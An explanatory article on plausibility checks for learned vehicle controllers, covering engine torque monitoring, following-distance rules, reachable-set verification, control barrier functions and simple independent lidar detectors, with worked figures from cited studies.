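# Cross-checking a learned controller with a second system: plausibility checks for machine-learning control of vehicles

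## What is a plausibility check, and why does a learned controller need one?

A plausibility check tests whether a control system's output could be right and safe, without recomputing the correct output. In a self-driving car, the output might be a planned path or a steering command, and the check runs just before the brakes, steering or motors act on it. The system that normally drives is the primary controller, and a second system, the checker, accepts or rejects what it proposes. After a rejection, a fallback takes over, such as a simpler driving program or a stored manoeuvre that stops the car. Some aircraft and robots use the same arrangement.

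Carmakers were already running plausibility checks on engine electronics in the 1990s, with no machine learning involved. The checks matter more now because a growing share of primary controllers are learned, and engineers cannot verify a learned controller the way they verify ordinary safety-critical software.

### One control cycle

A self-driving car repeats the same chain of steps as it drives. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a typical version in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and motion sensors supply raw data, and a stored map supplies the road layout. Localisation software works out where the car is. Perception software merges the data into one picture of the scene and identifies objects, lanes, traffic lights and free road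 surface. Prediction software estimates what other road users will do next, such as that a cyclist approaching a parked van will probably swing out. Planning software generates candidate trajectories, which are paths with a time or speed at each point, and chooses one. Control software converts that trajectory into target values for steering, throttle and brakes, and the actuators carry them out. The sensors detect the result as the next cycle begins.

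In Salako and Muhammad's scheme, the checker runs alongside the primary controller and evaluates both its intermediate and final outputs. A selector then lets the target values through, blocks them or switches to the fallback.

All this describes a modular system, in which each step is a separate piece of software whose output another program can inspect. An end-to-end model replaces these steps with one learned model that turns sensor data into a trajectory or straight into commands, which leaves a checker less to inspect. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, paired an end-to-end controller with a checker in simulation. They point out that a checker can monitor each module in a modular design, but their controller was a black box, so the checker could react only to the controller's hazardous actions.

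In a modular car, a check can be applied to perception, the trajectory or the final command. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) lists failures at all of these points: an object that perception misses or invents, a planned path that ends in a collision, and an actuator command that would take the car off the road. For each failure, the paper proposes comparison with a second channel (a separate chain of sensors, computing and software), among other remedies.

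A check on perception can catch an error before it affects anything, but it will also react to errors that don't matter, such as a missed parked car on a street the vehicle has already left. A check on the final command covers mistakes from every earlier stage, but a single steering angle reveals little about where the car will be in three seconds. The trajectory, which lies between perception and the final command, shows what the car is about to do early enough for a check to prevent it. Many end-to-end models also produce a trajectory.

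### Why a learned controller resists verification

Verifying a program means showing that it meets its specification, a written statement of what it must do. Somebody can write a specification for a hand-written brake controller, but nobody can write one for a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, so there is nothing to verify the network against. Chow, Richmond and colleagues observe in *Certified Control* that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because no short, explicit account of the right output for each input is available.

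A second obstacle is that the usual automated reasoning tools can't handle the size and structure of neural networks. Even conventional code has taken a lot of work to verify. Chow and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, which took some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Even if proofs took less work, the specification would still be missing.

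Retraining creates another problem. Under established safety practice, a critical system should change as little as possible, and each change should be clearly documented. Terrosi and colleagues contrast this with machine learning, where manufacturers collect data from their fleets and keep training the driving model. Each round of training changes the network's numerical weights and leaves no record that could help an engineer re-verify the result. For assurance purposes, the retrained model is a different controller from the one that passed its tests.

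That leaves testing, but a mature controller fails rarely and in ways that are hard to foresee. Nobody can stage every event that a car might meet, and a network that has handled thousands of cyclists is not guaranteed to handle the next one. Road testing alone would require an impractical number of miles to show that fatal errors are rare enough.

### Broken components and functional insufficiencies

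Safety engineering developed around faults, in which something breaks or the software contains a bug. Examples are a flipped bit in memory, a processor that fails and a program that locks up. A functional insufficiency, by contrast, is a dangerous shortcoming of a system that works as built. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated car turning right at a T-junction with every component in working order. Its cameras detect and track a pedestrian correctly, but the software fails to predict that the pedestrian will cross, so the car does not slow and the human driver has to take over.

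This distinction determines which safety mechanisms are useful. Engineers catch many faults with error-correcting memory and with watchdogs, which are timers that raise an alarm when a program stops sending a regular signal. Neither catches a detector that overlooks a pedestrian in the rain, because the detector still sends its signal on time and its memory has no errors. To catch that mistake, a checker has to examine the content of the output. This check can also catch a fault that has corrupted a trajectory, since a path into a wall is unacceptable whatever produced it.

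Insufficiencies also seem to be more common than faults. Fu and colleagues reviewed more than 2,500 disengagements, moments when automated driving ended during a test, in California's report for 2021. Insufficiencies accounted for five times as many as faults did. This ratio is rough because the companies' descriptions are often vague and a disengagement is not an accident. The researchers also watched 32 road-test videos, a little over ten hours in all, covering nine brands. They found 71 scenes in which the car perceived its surroundings incorrectly or made a wrong plan, and judged that 62 of these could have turned dangerous if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had behaved differently. Public videos can't establish a failure rate, but they do show the kinds of failure that occur, such as missed objects, ghost objects, wrong positions, misread signs, and odd or unsafe plans.

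### False alarms and missed hazards

A checker makes a yes-or-no decision about each proposal, so it can be wrong in two ways.

| | Carrying on would be safe | Carrying on would be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker accepts** | correct acceptance | missed hazard |
| **Checker rejects** | false alarm | correct rejection |

Salako and Muhammad illustrate these cells with an invented log. In one entry, the car is travelling at 14.9 metres per second, 23.1 metres from an object and closing at 7.5 metres per second. The checker correctly intervenes. In the next entry, the figures are 14.8, 22.4 and 7.3, and the checker intervenes again, but this is a false alarm. In both entries, the car is about 3.1 seconds from contact. Two entries later, at 20.9 metres, the checker lets the car carry on and misses a hazard. The checker receives more data than these three numbers, and the right decision can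 depend on the rest, for instance on whether the vehicle ahead is about to clear the lane.

Real decisions are hard to sort into the table because analysts can observe a decision's outcome only when the checker accepts it. When the checker rejects a decision, the car brakes, and a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation, and the answer then depends on the simulation.

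The table also leaves out timing. Terrosi and colleagues note that a checker may detect an obstacle and brake, but the vehicle may still hit it. They therefore count outcomes as well as verdicts. They define coverage as the number of crashes the checker prevents divided by the number the primary controller would have caused alone, so a correct rejection that comes too late to prevent a crash does not increase coverage.

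### A precedent without learning: engine control

Once carmakers replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with an electronic one, a computer error could make the engine deliver more torque, or turning force, than the driver wanted.

An early check compared the position of the pedal with the position of the throttle flap and treated a large difference as an error. The patent *Method and arrangement for controlling the drive unit of a motor vehicle* explains that this stopped working because newer engines also moved the throttle for other purposes, such as heating the catalytic converter, so the positions could differ when nothing was wrong. The patent proposes comparing effects instead of positions, and this method became part of a three-level design.

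Level 1 runs the engine. It reads the pedal and other sensors and sets the air supply, fuel and ignition.

Level 2 calculates the permissible torque from the engine speed and the driver's request, preferably read from a second pedal sensor that level 1 does not use for control. It calculates the actual torque from engine speed, ignition angle and engine load (roughly, how much air the engine draws in). If the actual torque stays above the permissible torque for longer than a set time, level 2 cuts the fuel to some or all cylinders or restricts the throttle. This comparison does not treat too little torque as an error. Level 2 also waits briefly after the driver eases off the pedal, because the permissible torque drops at once and the engine needs a moment to follow.

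Level 3 is needed to test level 2 because the first two levels can share a microcomputer, and a defect there could disrupt both the control and the monitoring. In the patent *Method and device for controlling a vehicle drive unit*, a separate module sends a test signal, for example every 200 milliseconds while the pedal is released. The signal makes level 2 calculate with false data that imply far too much torque. If level 2 works correctly, it detects a violation and reports it. If no report arrives, the module shuts off the engine's output stages or limits the engine's power.

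This check worked well for an engine on its own, but less well when other software also changed the torque. Gruenter (2011), in *Safety concept in electronic throttle control of internal combustion engine controllers*, a Porsche patent, gives the normal delay before the air supply is limited as about half a second. In trials, however, some errors went undetected for more than a minute because traction control or the rev limiter kept briefly reducing the torque while the underlying error persisted. Gruenter's solution uses a counter that rises during each violation and, while such functions are active, falls by only a fixed step when the torque dips, instead of resetting. This reduced the delay to 700 or 800 milliseconds.

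Even so, a German industry working group standardised the design under the name E-Gas, and Texas Instruments (2023) describes it as a well-trusted architecture that can be used in other applications where it fits. Großmann, Hirz and Fabian (2016), in *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept*, report that it is also used elsewhere in the car.

### When the output is a trajectory

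Torque is easier to check than a trajectory because it is a single number, and for this hazard less of it is safer. A trajectory consists of many numbers, and no change to them is always safer. Hard braking, for example, avoids the car in front but makes a collision from behind more likely. The engine check can also compare torque with the pedal position, an independent measure of what the driver wants. Nobody presses a pedal in a self-driving car, so the checker has to compare the trajectory with where the other vehicles are and what they may do.

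A plausibility check also has no single right answer to compare with. A car behind a slow cyclist may wait or pass with plenty of room, and two well-built planners may choose differently. Fu and colleagues cite this as the reason majority voting, a standard technique among identical computers, does not suit driving systems of different design. A mismatch between two trajectories is weak evidence that either is unsafe, so the check should test whether the proposed trajectory is among the acceptable ones.

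Checking a trajectory may be much easier than planning one. Drawing up a school timetable without clashes can take days, while checking a finished one for clashes takes minutes. A planner has to search many possible trajectories and weigh comfort, progress and traffic law, while a checker has to test only one trajectory against a few conditions. In this approach, as in older designs such as Simplex and doer/checker, engineers verify a small checker thoroughly and leave the large learned controller free to change. However, a checker that worked well with one version of the controller may work less well with the next.

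For this arrangement to work, the checker must meet three requirements, which Chow and colleagues call soundness, honesty and verifiability. Soundness means that it intervenes when safety requires it, across a wide range of normal conditions. Honesty means that it does not intervene otherwise. Verifiability means that it is simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing. Each requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a checker could be sound by never letting the car move, or honest by never intervening.

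Chow and colleagues argue that a conventional checker, one that interprets the scene for itself, cannot meet all three requirements. For example, a simple lidar checker might brake if more than a certain share of the laser points come back from too close. If the threshold is a tenth, the checker misses a motorcycle that blocks fewer points than that. If the threshold is much lower, the checker stops the car on an empty road when snow is falling. Software that filters out the snow would solve both problems, but the checker would lose the simplicity that made it verifiable. Automatic emergency braking is useful but may act too late to prevent a collision, so it does not meet the soundness requirement. Checkers that use the car's full perception system can be sound and honest, but they then depend on the same neural networks that nobody could verify.

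This argument rests on examples, so it doesn't rule out checkers that come close on all three counts. It does show that the difficulty lies in establishing the facts. Checking a proposal takes less work than finding one when the facts are given, but on the road they have to be established first. Chow and colleagues would leave that work to the primary controller too, and require it to submit with each proposal the sensor readings that show the way is clear.

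## How can a check judge a command before it is carried out?

This section assumes that the checker has the correct position and speed of every nearby road user, a large assumption that the next section examines. The checker still needs a rule for judging a command from those facts. Some rules compare a few numbers with fixed limits. Others predict everything the surrounding traffic could do in the next few seconds.

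### Limits on range, rate and grip

The tests that need the least computation ignore other road users. A range check compares each value in a trajectory with the most the vehicle can or should do, and a rate check compares each value with the previous one. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff tested a checking system in a BMW 7-series and set limits of this kind for its emergency trajectories. Acceleration along the road had to stay between −4 and 2 m/s², and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, within 10 m/s³. Curvature could not exceed 0.2 per metre, a turn with a radius of 5 metres.

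If a trajectory switches from accelerating at 2 m/s² to braking at 4 m/s² within a tenth of a second, the jerk is 60 m/s³ and the trajectory fails the check. Such a jump is more likely to come from a corrupted number than from a sensible manoeuvre. But a tight limit on jerk also lengthens emergency stops. At 10 m/s³, a car needs 0.8 seconds to build up to braking at 8 m/s², which adds nearly 8 metres to a stop from 20 m/s.

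Braking and cornering also share the same tyre grip, so the checker has to test them together. If a_max is the largest acceleration the tyres can provide in any direction, the trajectory must satisfy

a² + (v²κ)² ≤ a_max²

where a is the acceleration along the road, v the speed and κ the curvature. The term v²κ is the sideways acceleration in the bend. With an a_max of 8 m/s², a car at 20 m/s can take a bend with a radius of 50 metres, or 58 metres if it is braking at 4 m/s² as well. The 5-metre turn passes the range check, but at this speed it would need a sideways acceleration of 80 m/s². If rain halves the grip, the 50 metres become 100, so the verdict depends on an estimate of the road surface.

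A range check can reject a value or replace it with the nearest permitted one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call this replacement clamping. It works well for a single command, but clamping the curvature of a trajectory in a bend makes the car run wide, so the checker has to test the new path.

These tests take a few comparisons for each point of the trajectory. A pass shows only that the car can physically follow the trajectory, provided the grip estimate is right. The tests don't cover collisions, so a smooth trajectory into the back of a lorry would pass them all.

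A rule against touching other objects does not fix this if it covers only the present moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. A useful check has to look ahead at least as far as the car needs to stop.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that look ahead in this way. It comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, where Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to turn the legal duty of reasonable care into formulas. The simplest formula gives the gap a car must keep from the car in front:

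d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min, the least braking required of it. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops short of the front car. If the formula gives a negative value, the required gap is zero.

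For example, two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it starts braking, and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the required gap is about 40.4 metres.

Suppose the actual gap is 35 metres and the primary controller proposes to hold 20 m/s for the next three seconds. RSS lets the car continue during the response time, but then requires it to brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. The checker therefore rejects the proposal, although the gap is not shrinking and most drivers would see nothing wrong. German drivers learn to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 36 metres at this speed.

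The verdict depends heavily on the assumed values. The table changes only the hardest braking expected of the front car.

| Front car's hardest braking | Required gap | Verdict at 35 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | accept |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | reject |
| 12 m/s² | 48.7 m | reject |
| no limit | 65.4 m | reject |

The last row treats the front car as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. A car cannot determine how hard the one in front can brake, so they want regulators to set the value.

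Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which explains the settings in Intel's RSS software, describes the figures of 4 and 8 m/s² as a rule of thumb from German driving schools. Modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². Intel suggests a response time of 1 second and an acceleration of 3.5 m/s² as a cautious starting point. With those values, the two cars in the example would need about 66 metres between them. The software keeps the acceleration term even when the car plans to hold its speed, partly because a downhill slope could make the car speed up.

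A wrong value need not cause a crash, because the formula combines several pessimistic assumptions. If the front car brakes at 12 m/s² when the checker allowed for only 8, a gap of 19 metres is enough, provided the rear car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes hard, at 8 m/s². But the rear car is then relying on spare braking power, and the proof behind the rule no longer applies.

In the proof, a car sets off only when the gap in front is safe. The gap has to become unsafe before the car can hit the one in front. At that moment, the car still has exactly the distance it needs, and the required braking prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If the car has stopped, it waits for a safe gap, and the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of this rule and of its counterpart for two cars driving towards each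 other in one lane.

When several cars are nearby, the checker calculates a separate acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest, which takes a few arithmetic operations per car. This works only because no RSS rule requires a car to speed up when another approaches from behind. Such a rule could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and the checker would then have to consider all the vehicles together.

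The formula also misses some collisions. It compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough if the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Otherwise, they can collide while both are still moving. Suppose the front car brakes at 3 m/s² from 15 m/s, while the rear car holds 20 m/s for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car needs 35 metres to stop and the front car 37.5, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the rear car gains about 7.1 metres on the front car before their speeds match. Pek and Althoff use a second formula for such cases, which gives a required gap of about 7.1 metres.

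The required gap also depends on the road surface. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², while the front car is on dry asphalt, the gap in the first example rises above 200 metres. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how the state of the vehicle, the shape of the road and the environment affect RSS. They found that allowing for the worst case may severely restrict driving, and that in some situations no guarantee is possible.

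RSS guarantees that a car will not run into the one in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse, and the rear car can brake at b_min. It doesn't guarantee that no other vehicle will hit the car. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, so RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident. The proof also assumes that the measured gap and speeds are correct. If the checker overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the gap it requires will be 2.6 metres too short, and if perception misses the front car entirely, the checker can't apply the formula at all.

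### Everywhere the other road users could be

RSS has separate rules for separate kinds of encounter. Reachable-set checking uses one procedure for all of them. For each road user, the checker starts from the measured position and speed and computes every place that this road user could occupy at each moment in the next few seconds, within limits on speed, acceleration and, usually, traffic law. It then computes the space that its own car would occupy if it followed the proposed trajectory. The trajectory passes if the two never overlap:

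E(t) ∩ O(t) = ∅ for every time t up to the horizon

where E(t) is the space taken up by the checker's own car and O(t) is all the space the others could take up. Exact sets are generally too hard to compute, so programs compute slightly larger ones. This error is on the safe side, since it can cause a false alarm but not a missed hazard.

These sets grow quickly. If a car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and might brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², its possible positions span 5 metres after one second, 20 after two and 45 after three, assuming no speed limit narrows the range. Sideways movement enlarges the set further. A checker that required a comfortable ten-second trajectory to avoid the whole set would reject nearly every trajectory.

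Pek and Althoff avoid this problem by verifying only the first part of the trajectory and adding an emergency manoeuvre to the end of that part. The checker looks for the last point on the trajectory from which a safe escape still exists. From there it plans a stop, or a swerve followed by a stop, that avoids everywhere other road users could be. The manoeuvre must end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place or following another car at a safe distance. The rule for that following distance is much like the one in RSS.

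The car drives only on verified combinations of this kind. In each planning cycle, the checker tries to verify a new one. If it succeeds, the car switches to the new one. If it fails, the car continues on the old one, which still includes a verified stop. Since the car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and each cycle either finds a new safe plan or keeps the old one, the car always has a safe plan to follow. A rejection doesn't mean immediate emergency braking, because the old plan may have another second or two of normal driving before its stop begins, and by then the checker may have accepted a new plan.

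The checker rejects more commands when its emergency manoeuvre is a gentler stop. The stop takes longer, so the checker has to predict further ahead, and the area that other vehicles might occupy grows. From 20 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s² takes 5. In twice the time, the stretch of road that the car ahead might occupy becomes about four times as long. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between stopping comfortably and avoiding too many rejections.

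Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and wove from side to side, then placed a foam car in the lane. The planner drove straight towards the obstacle, and the emergency trajectory stopped the car just in front of it. This strongly supports the claim that the check works with any planner, learned or not, although some of the moving obstacles in the other experiments were simulated.

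They also recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and tested afterwards whether the checker would have accepted the driver's inputs. On the drive with the most rejections, the checker failed to verify 101 of 6,157 inputs. Slightly under half of these rejections were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front. The most common cause of unjustified rejections was that the prediction did not include right-of-way rules, so the checker assumed that an oncoming car might turn across the driver's path even when it should have waited.

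The main difficulty is computing time. A result is useful only if it arrives before the next control decision, which *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) puts at 10 to 100 milliseconds away. In the Munich recordings, prediction took 20 milliseconds on average and planning the emergency trajectory another 16. Computing time rises with the number of road users, so Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, compute a rough, overcautious answer first and refine it if time remains. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which less computing time leads to larger sets and therefore more false alarms.

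Another way to save time is to do the difficult analysis in advance. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) used a theorem prover to derive an arithmetic condition that a simulated racing car could test almost instantly. The proof used a simple model without wheel slip or counter-steering, and on one track the condition raised alarms while the car stayed close to the centre line. A reachable-set check on the same run raised none. The researchers combined the two checks so that the fallback took over only when the reachable-set check failed.

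Using the sets instead of a single best guess about each road user makes a measurable difference. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a language model chose driving actions such as "accelerate" and "move to the right lane", and a checker computed whether any safe path was compatible with each choice. In one recorded scene near a traffic light, the model was instructed to drive faster and first suggested accelerating and changing lanes. The checker rejected this because after 2.4 seconds no position was left that avoided the vehicle ahead. It also rejected the second suggestion, then accepted the third, which was to slow down and stay in lane. A check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took more than five seconds to answer.

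In simulated motorway traffic, with 30 runs in each setting, between 73% and 83% of runs ended without a collision when the checker predicted only the most likely movement of each vehicle. The figure varied with the number of lanes and traffic density. When the checker predicted the full set of possible movements and applied no traffic rules, every run ended without a collision. The comparison is not exact, because the set-based check looked 1.6 seconds ahead and the single-prediction check looked 3 seconds ahead. The simulated vehicles also followed a standard driver model and the checker had perfect information about them, so these runs did not test what happens when those assumptions fail.

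Pek and Althoff's guarantee assumes that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view and that other road users do nothing illegal. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the result legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the law. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that people follow common-sense rules, but their own prediction may also leave out a driver who runs a red light. It can adapt once someone starts to break the law, but this helps only if the car still has time to react, so neither method can handle a sudden illegal move at close range.

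### Correcting a command instead of rejecting it

If a proposed acceleration is slightly too strong, it seems wasteful to reject the whole proposal when a gentler one would do. A control barrier function lets the checker calculate the gentler one. It is a number, h, that is positive or zero in states that count as safe. The checker limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

With γ = 0.5 per second, h can fall no faster than half its current value per second. This limit shrinks as h approaches zero, so h never crosses zero. The rule barely restricts a car with a large margin.

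*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses car-following as its example, with h equal to the gap minus 1.8 times the speed of the following car. The 1.8 comes from the half-the-speedometer rule, converted to metres per second. If the gap is 40 metres and both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, h is 40 − 36 = 4 metres, and it may fall by at most 2 metres per second. Because the speeds are equal, the gap isn't changing, so h falls at 1.8 times the following car's acceleration. The acceleration therefore cannot exceed 2 ÷ 1.8, or about 1.1 m/s². The checker reduces a request for 2 m/s² from the primary controller to 1.1 m/s², but leaves a request for 1 m/s² unchanged.

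At a gap of 36 metres, h is zero and the car must not accelerate. At 35 metres, h is −1 and the car has to brake, but at only 0.3 m/s². The barrier function brings the car back to its proper distance gradually. In the same situation, the RSS example required at least 4 m/s², because RSS allows for the front car braking hard at any moment.

When a command has several parts, such as steering and acceleration, the checker looks for the permitted combination closest to the request. It minimises the squared difference between the requested and corrected commands while meeting the barrier condition and staying within the limits of the brakes and steering. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applied the method to cruise control and lane keeping.

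The guarantee fails if no command within the car's limits meets the condition. Suppose a car at 4 m/s cuts in 36 metres ahead of one at 20 m/s. Then h is zero and the gap is closing at 16 m/s, so the condition requires braking at 8.9 m/s². If the brakes can manage only 8 m/s², the program has no solution. The car could still stop in 25 metres, well short of the other one, but the method no longer provides a command to do so. It is worse when the method counts an unsafe state as safe. At 30 m/s and 54 metres from a stationary lorry, the car passes the check because h is zero, but it needs 56 metres to stop.

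Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trace this weakness to a condition that constrains only the next step. They instead calculate what would happen if every vehicle now braked to a standstill along its route, and use the smallest safety margin along the way as h. If that braking plan is safe at one step, the rest of it is still safe at the next, so the checker can always find a permitted command. The verified stop in reachable-set checking rests on similar reasoning, but here the checker can make a small correction instead of switching to the stop.

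In simulations of a roundabout and an intersection, Xu and colleagues' checker prevented every collision that the learned controllers would otherwise have caused. Older barrier methods and other checkers failed to prevent some collisions, lost their guarantee, or resorted to full braking far more often. In a test based on recorded roundabout traffic, the checked controllers had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'. But Xu and colleagues assume that all the automated vehicles cooperate and broadcast their positions and routes without delay or loss. A car in today's mixed traffic can't rely on this assumption, which is much stronger than assuming that other road users obey the law.

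Corrections can be large. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a learned barrier function corrected a human driver's commands on a real track. It changed the angle of the front wheels by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) and cut the requested torque by more than 1,200 newton-metres before bends. In one bend, the real car stayed on the track, while a simulation of the driver's original commands took the car off it. Corrections this large give the checker much of the control over the car, so it needs a good model of how the car responds. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real vehicle behaves significantly differently from the model.

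A barrier function can also work without recognising objects. The one in *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) corrects a neural network's steering based on the shortest distance to a wall in the lidar readings. However, its guarantee covers only the present moment and the surfaces that the lidar has measured.

### Comparing the plan with a second planner's

Another option is to run a second planner and compare the two trajectories. The checker could measure how far apart the two planned positions are at each moment, and reject the first trajectory if the largest distance exceeds a threshold:

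max over t of |p₁(t) − p₂(t)| ≤ ε

But two good plans can differ, as with the car behind the slow cyclist, and the distance between them can be large. If a box lies in the middle of a wide, empty road, one planner might pass it 1.5 metres to the left and the other 1.5 metres to the right. Both trajectories are safe, but they are 3 metres apart. A threshold loose enough to allow this would also allow a car to drift most of the way into the next lane. Averaging the two trajectories would be worse, because the average runs straight into the box. Pek and Althoff treat the choice between left and right as a separate decision that has to come before their planner can calculate the details.

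Timing has the same effect. If one planner follows the cyclist at 5 m/s and the other passes at 10 m/s, the two plans are 20 metres apart after four seconds.

In their language-model tests, Lin and colleagues compared the model's choices with those of human drivers in recorded urban scenes. In nearly all the scenes, the human stayed in lane. In those scenes, the model's first choice passed the safety check about 90% of the time but matched the human's choice only about 40% of the time. A checker that required a match would have rejected many safe proposals. These choices were broad, such as whether to accelerate or keep a steady speed, and full trajectories can differ in many more ways.

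Agreement between the planners does not prove safety either. If both miss the same pedestrian, they may produce identical trajectories through the place where the pedestrian is standing. The comparison therefore guarantees nothing without separate evidence that the two planners rarely make the same mistake at the same time. It also does not reveal each planner's assumptions about other road users. This method requires a complete second planner, which takes far more computing than a distance formula.

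A second planner's channel is more useful if it checks the first planner's proposal than if it requires its own trajectory. It can test the proposal against its own picture of the scene, using a following-distance rule or reachable sets. It then accepts passing the box on either side, as long as the path is clear. If it rejects the proposal, the reason is specific, such as a pedestrian that only one of the channels has detected.

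## What does the checker know about the road?

The rules in the previous section need the position and speed of every nearby road user. If the checker takes these from the primary controller's own list of objects, which is the easiest source, it would approve a path that hits a pedestrian the controller has missed. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the fatal crashes that involved automated driving and found an established or suspected failure to detect an obstacle in every one.

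In Simplex, an older design, a simple, verified controller can take over from a complex one, but the same perception software interprets the sensor data for both. Chow and colleagues point out that this puts perception in the trusted base, the part of a system that must work for the safety guarantee to hold.

The alternative is to give the checker its own perception, but full perception would again require neural networks that engineers can't verify. There are four main ways around this: give the checker a much simpler perception task, make the primary controller supply evidence, build two full perception systems from different sensors, or monitor the learned model for signs of trouble.

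### A simpler detector

A checker can prevent a collision by detecting that something is in the way, without identifying it. Neural detectors usually detect and classify objects at the same time, so trouble classifying an object can make them miss it altogether. In Synergistic Redundancy, the checker only detects whether an obstacle exists. It uses Depth Clustering, a hand-written algorithm that groups neighbouring lidar returns into objects by their geometry.

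Because the method is geometric, Bansal and colleagues could work out when it is certain to succeed. With their simulated lidar, it always detects an obstacle y metres high at a distance of x metres if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

Detection is guaranteed within 21.2 metres for the back of a saloon car, which is assumed to be 0.75 metres high. A car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² can stop within that distance from 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), allowing 10 milliseconds for computing and a margin of 0.1 metres. For an object 30 centimetres high, the guaranteed detection distance falls to 9 metres and the speed to about 11.5 m/s. The guarantee therefore depends on the smallest object that the car has to stop for.

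The primary controller is Apollo 5.0, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. While Apollo detects objects and plans as usual, Depth Clustering also processes the lidar data. The checker then looks for obstacles that Depth Clustering has found and Apollo has not. If it finds one, it works out whether the car could hit the obstacle within the time the car needs to stop. If so, it applies the emergency brake. Otherwise, it only informs Apollo.

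The checker also limits the car's speed, and lowers the limit in haze and fog because they shorten the lidar's range. By a rule of thumb in the paper, haze cuts the safe speed to about a third and dense fog to a tenth.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design by placing a stationary vehicle in front of a simulated car. They used ten distances from 10 to 100 metres and eight starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s, and ran each combination ten times. In one set of runs, they made the checker behave as if Apollo had missed the obstacle. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the results matched those of a car that braked fully from the first moment, so the car crashed only when immediate full braking could not have prevented it. Some faster runs also ended safely, partly because the lidar often detects objects beyond the guaranteed range.

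The lidar detector took 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for the equivalent step in Apollo. In the worst case, detection and fault handling together could take 48 milliseconds, more than the 10 in the formula. Allowing for this would lower the safe speed only slightly, to about 17.4 m/s.

The check covers only detection. If Apollo detects an obstacle and drives into it anyway, the checker does not intervene. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The checker brakes until Apollo detects the deer, then releases the brake. Hitting the deer may avoid a worse collision with other traffic, but the checker cannot determine whether it would. Such cases would need a separate check on the trajectory.

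### Borrowing the lane lines

A detector this simple can't locate the lanes either, so it may brake for a car parked beside the lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the checker use the primary controller's learned lane detection. The checker still brakes for an obstacle that the primary controller missed in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores obstacles beyond that lane.

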